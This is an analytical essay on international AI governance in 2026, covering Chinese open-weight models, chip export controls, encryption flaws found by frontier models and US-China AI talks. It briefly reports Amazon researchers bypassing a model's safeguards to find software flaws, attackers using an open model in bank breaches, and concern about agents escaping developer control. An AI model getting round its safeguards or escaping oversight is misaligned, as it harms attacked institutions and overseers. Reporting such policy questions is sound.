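Most of the chairmen's argument concerns ordinary business use, with Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as examples. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Regulators usually control foreign technology through sales, imports or contracts, and there were none in these cases.

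The chairmen compare these models to the Huawei equipment that American telephone networks had to remove at public expense. They argue that models are worse, because users can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products until nobody knows where they came from. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Beijing can't switch off or recall a copy that runs on an American server. Companies could still come to depend on the next version, though, and the chairmen report that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate terms. They also worry about hidden flaws that ordinary tests might miss. Their report is weak evidence of how common the practice is, because they wrote as Republican politicians making a case against China and present the three companies as illustrations.

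Proposed remedies include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American open-weight alternatives. Congress could do both without the agreement of other governments. Neither would affect criminals, since procurement rules don't constrain them, and more American open-weight models would add to the number of models that nobody can withdraw after release.

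Attackers are using such models. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial firms. According to public reports cited by the chairmen, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer security, powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea's AI law was in force by then, but it gave the government no authority over a file published in China.

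The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the centre's explanation that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Keeping every model closed would therefore not have stopped all the attacks. The centre also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

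A government can do a lot to protect its own networks, at least against attacks of this kind, but it cannot control which models attackers have. That depends on the few countries whose developers publish the weights of near-frontier models, currently mainly China and, since Amazon released Ergo, the United States. An agreement on open weights would need far fewer signatories than a global treaty, but it would achieve almost nothing without China.

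### Discoveries that others can make

Encryption protects payments and private messages with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. In the second half of 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics now in use. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, which warned the public on 2 December without naming the affected algorithms.

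Officials described the danger inconsistently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) compares two notices from that day. In one, the NSA alone wrote of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and uses different mathematics without the newly found weaknesses.

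The New York Times then reported that the NSA had gone further in private. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report: the agency had asked both companies to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the NSA. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research. On 8 December the NSA disputed these reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The reports rely on unnamed sources, so it remains unsettled whether the NSA made the request.

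OpenAI and Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied it in the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause and observed that "American labs are not the only research labs".

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing research, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, does support close coordination over how and when to disclose a dangerous discovery. Encryption has earned trust by surviving open attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption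 products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument does not depend on it.

The strongest support for her argument is that two rival companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other. If their models' abilities made this possible, a developer a few months behind could probably do the same soon, and an American request would not bind a laboratory in Beijing or Paris.

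A pause could still be useful. Organisations need a long time to replace their encryption, and even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, expect to finish in the first half of 2027. Delaying the discovery of a practical attack by a few months would protect many of the organisations that switch next. It would also mean there was no result for spies to steal. But a pause would stop defenders from learning which systems are weakest. Whether it helps overall depends on how far behind the other laboratories are and how quickly everyone else changes their encryption, and the public evidence on both is poor.

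Defending against these attacks takes less international agreement than pausing the research. The post-quantum standards are public, so a bank in Frankfurt can adopt them without the US government's permission. But the bank has to plan without knowing which of its current systems are weak, because the US government and two American companies decided together what to disclose. A single government could not pause this research worldwide, but it could share more of what it knows with its allies.

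### Rules that do not match

Each law defines an incident in its own way, which partly explains the gap in reporting duties around the Medicare breach and makes companies do the same work several times. The burden is smaller where rules overlap. OpenAI, for example, already handles the Californian and European risk categories in a single process. Some duplication is useful, because a second tester with a different method can find a problem the first one missed.

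Companies may also release products first, or only, where the rules are lighter. Europe has several well-known examples.

| Product | Release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Privacy objections to training on Europeans' posts |
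| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can read images | September 2024 | Licence excludes EU companies | "Unpredictable" regulation, according to Meta |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | EU competition rules on opening devices to rivals |

None of these delays came from the AI Act's duties for frontier models, which did not apply until August 2025. Privacy and competition law mattered more. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models for only four months, so it is too early to know whether the safety duties will keep models out of Europe. The most abrupt loss of access came in June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

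Delaying the release of a dangerous frontier model in Europe does little to protect Europeans from it. If a company withholds a model with strong hacking abilities from the EU but sells it elsewhere, criminals outside Europe can still use it against a hospital in Lyon. Meta's licence for Llama kept law-abiding European companies from building on the models, but the weights were public, so the licence could not stop anyone in Europe from getting a copy.

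Europe's rules could reduce these differences if companies or governments elsewhere adopted them. Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Sometimes a company follows EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and sometimes another government copies the law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that parts of the AI Act would spread in both ways, though they wrote before the Act was final and before ChatGPT was released.

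Whether European rules affect a company's products elsewhere depends largely on whether the company can separate its European product from the rest. Apple and Meta could switch features off by location, so the European rules did not change their products elsewhere. A frontier model is harder to divide. Its developer trains it once, at enormous cost, and usually serves the same weights in Texas and in Spain, so a developer that tests a model for the AI Office also learns about the model that Texans use. OpenAI's single process is a modest example of this effect, but Europe's influence on it is difficult to separate from California's, and many developers had begun testing for dangerous abilities before either law existed.

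Other governments have followed the EU less than its officials might have hoped. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's in placing extra duties on AI in sensitive uses, and Brazil's Senate passed a bill with risk categories in December 2024. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and has no penalties for companies. The size of the EU market seems to lead companies that want European customers to adopt the EU's testing and paperwork. It has much less influence over a Chinese developer that publishes its model weights and doesn't need European revenue.

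### The case for different rules

These problems do not mean every country should have the same rules. Nobody yet knows which rules for advanced AI work best, and governments that try different ones can learn from one another. After a few years, officials could compare how many serious incidents were caught under the European, Californian and Chinese rules, and at what cost. They would need comparable records, which the United Nations panel finds largely missing.

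A single global rule can also be wrong everywhere at once. When the EU's date for its high-risk rules proved too early, postponing it took one amendment and a little over eight months. Changing the same date in a treaty with a hundred members would probably have taken much longer. A global rule would also have to satisfy governments with very different values. Because China has political tests for chatbots, a worldwide standard for safe answers would either need Beijing's approval or have to be very vague.

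National regulators can act quickly. Italy's privacy authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with age checks and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data. In January 2025 the same authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot ten days after the release of the R1 model. It could not block R1's weights, which anyone in Italy could still download.

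The case for letting countries set different rules is strongest for definitions and tests. Countries disagree about privacy, political speech and the right amount of paperwork, and a bad choice mostly harms the country that made it. They could still agree on a few technical matters, such as how to describe a test result, while keeping their own pass marks.

A single government can solve only part of the problem of late warnings. Australia can require notice of incidents without waiting for a treaty, and its law could become a model for others. But countries would benefit from agreeing on what counts as an incident and whom to tell, because the developer, the computers and the victim may be in three different countries.

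In cryptography, countries can set different rules for defence, but a pause in research would need common rules. Each country can choose its own timetable for replacing old encryption, and some variety in the replacements might even help, since a flaw in one would not expose everybody. But if one capable laboratory continued its research during a pause, the others would be giving up knowledge to gain an uncertain amount of time.

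The case for letting each country experiment with its own rules is weakest for open-weight models. Once one country allows a release, people everywhere can use the model, and a government that regrets the decision cannot undo it. Some countries may reasonably accept that risk to get cheap models that no foreign company can switch off. But their choice also exposes other countries, including those whose hospitals and banks would be attacked.

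## Do chip export controls replace coordination or prevent it?

The US government can make it harder for Chinese developers to get computing power, even though it cannot make them test their models or keep the weights private. Export controls require a licence to sell or supply listed goods, such as AI chips, to certain foreign users. Because the US can impose these controls without China's agreement, supporters see them as a substitute for coordination, while critics argue that they make coordination harder.

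### How the chip controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It classifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Exporters need a licence for chips above a set level. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others with a presumption of refusal. Chinese firms cannot buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB300.

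The controls also reach beyond American territory. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, but the US rules cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026).

Other controls cover the machines that make chips. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 to limit China's ability both to buy high-end chips and to manufacture them, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The most important chipmaking machines are Dutch. ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print the smallest circuits, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. Dutch and Japanese rules differ from the American ones. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*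 (2026) reports that some US senators want to compel both countries to match them.

### Rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this view in 2014. A company in Beijing could therefore train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

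A rule that took effect on 19 November closed most of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent company. The requirement also applies if the companies are from other countries under a US arms embargo.

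Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Nvidia's H200 chip has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. A Chinese developer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected operators, but these would be little use for training a frontier model, which needs many thousands of chips working closely together.

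Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The requirement does not apply to the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies, although the same chips could train a language model. Officials will therefore have to rely heavily on what data centres know about their customers.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. American companies building data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

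| How a Chinese developer could get chips | US rule in December 2026 | Main practical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Buy Blackwell chips | Barred | Smuggling and diversion weaken the ban |
| Buy H200 chips | Licence, reviewed case by case | Chinese customs has blocked deliveries |
| Buy through a subsidiary abroad | Licence required since 2023 | Exporters must find out who owns the buyer |
| Rent large amounts abroad | Licence required since 19 November, with 90 days for existing services | Data centres must identify the real user |

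In July, before the November rule, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. Buying the servers would have required a licence, but BIS's long-standing interpretation allowed renting computing power in Thailand. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable.

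The other dispute concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

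### The H200 in China

The United States loosened one chip control in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to sell China the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions. For example, the combined performance of the exported chips must not exceed 50% of the performance shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and the buyer must have checks to stop military users from reaching the chips remotely.

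Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Full orders would have brought about 750,000 chips to China. In a 2025 count that was far from complete, Pilz and colleagues had found the equivalent of only 110,000 H100s there. But a US trade official said in July that "very few" H200s had reached China and Hong Kong. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in mid-September.

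China's AI companies want Nvidia's chips, but its security officials worry about depending on them, writes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a May 2026 collection of short essays by specialists. In the same collection, Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS adds that buying from Nvidia means depending on Taiwan, where the chips are made, which Beijing finds even harder to accept. For this chip, at least, the Chinese government has been a bigger obstacle than the American one.

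### How much do the controls slow China?

Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Comparing single sites exaggerates the gap between the two countries. In the United Nations panel's figures for large clusters, China had a fifth of the American total.

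The clearest evidence about rented chips comes from unnamed people familiar with two Chinese developers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This is a worst-case forecast. BIS may grant some licences, and the 90-day period for existing services has not ended.

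Suppose each Moonshot flagship is two months behind the frontier when it appears, and the company releases nothing in between. If it releases a flagship every six months, its lag grows from two months to eight before the next one, and averages five. If such a delay stretches the interval to a year, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. The delay would add three months to the average lag, and more if Moonshot also fell further behind at each release. Other Chinese developers might release models in the meantime, but many face the same shortage.

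The second developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The model was already behind schedule before the rule, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one.

Scarcity also gives Chinese developers a reason to use their chips more efficiently. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems with comparatively little computing power, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026). Kratsios alleges that Moonshot achieved this partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable. If so, some of the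 apparent efficiency came from work done on American chips.

After four years of controls, the best Chinese models are about three months behind the best public American ones on the most favourable measure. Nobody can observe how far behind they would be without the controls. Chinese developers do face a shortage of chips, but so far it seems to have delayed them by months rather than years.

### Controls on models

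The US government applied export controls to AI models themselves in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the models' release. The company switched both models off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

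According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Partners abroad waited longer for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards against hacking. When the controls ended, only some American organisations had regained access to it, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to others.

Officials had issued the order after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic then found that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the danger was small. If its findings were right, though, the order kept Europeans from using an American model for something a Chinese model could also do.

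European governments had little influence over the decision. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU had to negotiate with the White House, and that the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) calls the episode a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

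The practical harm was probably modest. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that Europeans could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or open-weight models, and that European public services did not yet depend heavily on American AI. Cyber defence was the main exception, because defenders need models like Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers do. The EU had not obtained access to an earlier Mythos model until about two months after the first American organisations did.

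The commentary recommends that Europe build more data centres, partly because American developers short of computing power would then need European goodwill. It also recommends that Europe work with countries such as Japan, South Korea and Canada to test models and monitor incidents. The cut-off may therefore encourage coordination among America's allies while making them more cautious about relying on Washington.

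Europeans still have no published standard for when the United States might cut off a model again. The November chip rule removed an unenforced export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025.

### Rare earths

China has a comparable tool in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and the machines that make chips. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In October 2025 Beijing announced licensing rules that, like the American chip controls, reached some foreign products, including those containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended the rules until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with the United States.

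The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). It is less clear whether the suspension of the rare-earth rules ends on the same date.

Rare earth controls take effect faster than chip controls. A car factory can run out of magnets within weeks, while a shortage of chips slows a developer over several training runs. China's threat is therefore more useful in a short crisis. Europe depends on China for rare earths and on the United States for chips and frontier models, although both countries' chip industries need European lithography machines.

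Fear of a wider dispute may already affect how the United States enforces its chip export controls. When reporters asked about Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argues in the DigiChina collection that both governments have overused their supply chains as weapons, because each control invites retaliation and neither side gains lasting leverage.

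### Time for safety

The safety case for chip controls is that a lead gives developers time to be careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger, and Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the United States having time to spare at the critical moment. If controls delay Chinese developers by six months, American developers could spend those months testing their models without losing first place.

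The US government has not justified the November rule as a way to gain time for safety research. BIS says it wants to prevent rivals from using American computing power for weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A delay can serve these security aims even if nobody uses the time for safety research. Trump has said that he wants to keep America's lead and is reluctant to add guardrails. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days in September after a safety failure, but no rule requires companies to use a lead for safety work. American developers also compete mainly with one another, and controls on China do not ease that pressure.

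Controls could also give Washington something to trade for Chinese commitments on safety, if the United States were willing to relax them and China wanted what it was offered. China's treatment of the H200 casts doubt on its interest, although Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines might be more tempting. As for US willingness, the US trade representative said after the May summit in Beijing that chip controls had not come up.

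The argument for buying time is reasonable in principle, but current American policy does little to use that time. The bargaining argument is weaker because neither government has publicly shown interest in such a trade.

### Distrust and self-sufficiency

Critics say the controls push China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the controls useless. Beijing does want self-sufficiency, and the controls give it more reason to. But it has kept out H200s that the United States was willing to sell, so relaxing the controls would not necessarily end that effort. The Horinger estimate suggests that Huawei is still a long way from replacing Nvidia.

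There is better evidence that the controls increase distrust, though they can also make China more interested in talking. Lee recounts that Chinese officials first saw Anthropic's Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They later worried that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. That fear gave Beijing a reason to discuss rules on misuse and crisis communication. Triolo suggests that Washington consider letting China share in some defensive uses of such models.

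The controls have not stopped the two governments from meeting. The November rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and both leaders spoke warmly. Ng reports four results from their earlier meetings in May and September, none of them about chips: a trade board, an investment board, an extension of the truce and a promise to improve communication about AI risks.

Leaving chips out probably made those modest agreements easier to reach, because neither side had to give up anything important. Leaving them out would be a much greater problem for an agreement on the pace of AI development. The most practical limits on training are limits on computing power, and the United States has roughly five times as much of it as China. Freezing current capacity would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would have little reason to agree unless the chip controls were part of the negotiation.

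## What have governments agreed so far?

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to open a line for reporting AI incidents to each other. An American official says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. These commitments don't limit what American or Chinese companies may build or release, and they don't cover the two countries' dispute over chips.

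Europe is not part of these talks. It belongs to most of the wider bodies that deal with AI, but only the United Nations process and a series of international summits have brought all three powers together.

### The dialogue that lapsed

American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to regard the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had once done, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

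In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington in January 2025, without a second round.

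Trump and Xi revived the idea of official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry statement of 19 May, which said the leaders had agreed to launch a "government-to-government dialogue on AI". Trump said only that they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails".

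Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in these talks on both trade and AI, described a narrower purpose. He wanted a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Fudan analysts think this focus made the talks easier. Criminals who used AI to attack the financial system would threaten both countries, so officials could discuss them without discussing what the two governments might do to each other.

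Bessent's aim is hard to reconcile with open weights, however, because criminals can download them too. A protocol based on a literal reading of his words would have to restrict what Chinese developers release, and there is no sign that Beijing has agreed to that.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials had prepared the AI agreements the weekend before, during trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called that exchange the two sides' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held one in Geneva. Bessent said the two governments wanted a common understanding of major risks such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), which describes the plans for the dialogue and an emergency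 line.

The leaders did not sign a joint document on AI. The White House published the American version late on Friday night in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese version on Saturday in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages on AI together.

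| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
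| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The sentences about the incident channel are almost identical, so the negotiators probably agreed on the wording. The deadlines differ slightly, and an exchange in October would have met the American one but not the Chinese one.

The disagreement over terminology is more obvious. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the term, its spokesperson began the answer with the usual Chinese term for artificial intelligence, according to Beijing News' *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). Two months later, in China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi spoke of artificial intelligence and Trump of super intelligence. The difference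 does little harm as long as officials on both sides know that the American term covers all AI. But it shows that the White House can announce an agreement that Beijing does not put into practice, which matters for the military understanding.

AI was seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. After the list, Xinhua added that the two countries' armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but it did not connect this memorandum to the AI channel. If an AI system on a warship caused an incident, officers and diplomats would have to work out which of the two channels to use.

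### What the incident channel still lacks

The two governments have published one sentence each about the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. The Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, lists what remained to be settled in the autumn: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that the two sides had left specific questions for November because time had been very short in September.

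Neither the United States nor China has said publicly which office will staff its end of the channel between them. If an American developer discovered that one of its agents had broken into a hospital network in Chengdu, no federal law would require it to tell the US government. If it did, the warning could plausibly be passed on by the Treasury, which negotiated the channel; the NSA, which decides which frontier models the government reviews; or the State Department, which handles diplomacy. The candidates to receive it in Beijing include the foreign ministry, which led the Geneva talks; the commerce ministry, which reported on the September exchange; and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services.

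American officials would then have to decide how much to reveal. A warning that an agent has entered a hospital somewhere in China gives the hospital little to act on. A useful warning would explain how the agent got in, but that could reveal a flaw that American hospitals also have and show what an unreleased American model can do. Chinese officials might ask for the agent's records or for proof that the company had shut it down. The September texts do not require either side to answer such requests.

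It is also unclear whether misuse counts as an incident. Bessent's example of runaway agents suggests that the Americans were thinking of systems that escape their developer's control. A criminal who attacks a bank with downloaded Chinese weights has full control of the model, and the Chinese government may not consider the attack its incident. But this kind of attack has worried American officials for much of the autumn.

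Several commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up that link in 1963 through a memorandum that specified the equipment and the cable route, and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader. They did not commit to sending any particular message until 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI channel is therefore at an earlier stage than the 1963 link was when the two governments signed the memorandum, although a line can be useful before there are rules on when to use it.

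A direct line between governments is useful only if both sides answer it. The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up a direct telephone link, but in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have often withheld military contact when relations are bad, which is when an AI channel would be most valuable.

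### The military understanding

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said, more narrowly, that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", and repeated this version later in the interview.

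The difference would matter if a commander sent out two hundred drones that then chose their own targets. This would satisfy the narrower promise, because a human launched the operation, but it would break the broader one, because no human took part in the decision to strike each target. Automatic missile defences raise a similar problem, since they often have to fire before a person could approve the shot.

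Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026). Existing policy in both countries would allow a loose interpretation, under which both governments could probably say that they already keep humans involved. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not mean that a person must approve every shot. Tanner and colleagues report that Trump ordered an update of this directive in June. At the United Nations, China has called for a ban on a narrow class of autonomous weapons, defined partly by being impossible to stop once they have started.

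As far as the public record shows, Beijing has not confirmed the understanding in Bessent's words. In the official Chinese account of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, published by the news agency Xinhua (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi calls for the two countries to strengthen communication, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The account does not mention military decisions. It presents the statement about human control as Xi's own view rather than listing it among the points both sides agreed. Xi had used similar words in his opening remarks in Washington, so the Shenzhen account adds little to what he had already said in public.

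The evidence for this agreement is weaker than for the Lima understanding, which both governments published. Bessent is a senior official who travelled with Trump, and he called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip, so he is unlikely to have invented it. The two leaders may well have talked about military AI and agreed in general terms. But the Treasury secretary has no authority over weapons, and a remark in a television interview does not bind the Pentagon or the Chinese army.

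### Did the November session take place?

On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would have been the first American-Chinese exchange on testing since the two governments revived their talks, and it would have gone well beyond the September texts, which mention only risks and benefits.

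There is no clear public sign that the session happened. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen describes a meeting of the leaders, with China's chief trade negotiator, He Lifeng, also present, but does not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue. Reuters' report of Bessent's interview the next day covered military AI, chips and trade, but did not mention an exchange on testing. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's Caixin article on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the next session as set for November.

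By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a session or published any results. Officials may have met in private, may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or may have let the date pass. Trump and Xi did agree in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for US-China relations as a whole, and they are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

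The first global AI summit took place at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a non-binding declaration there, agreeing that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They also supported a scientific report on AI safety, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led since then.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to producing a promise about the pace of AI development. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, committed to defining thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to not developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, each company set its own thresholds, and some developers have since made their promises more conditional on what rivals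 do. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the EU said they would work towards shared thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the statement.

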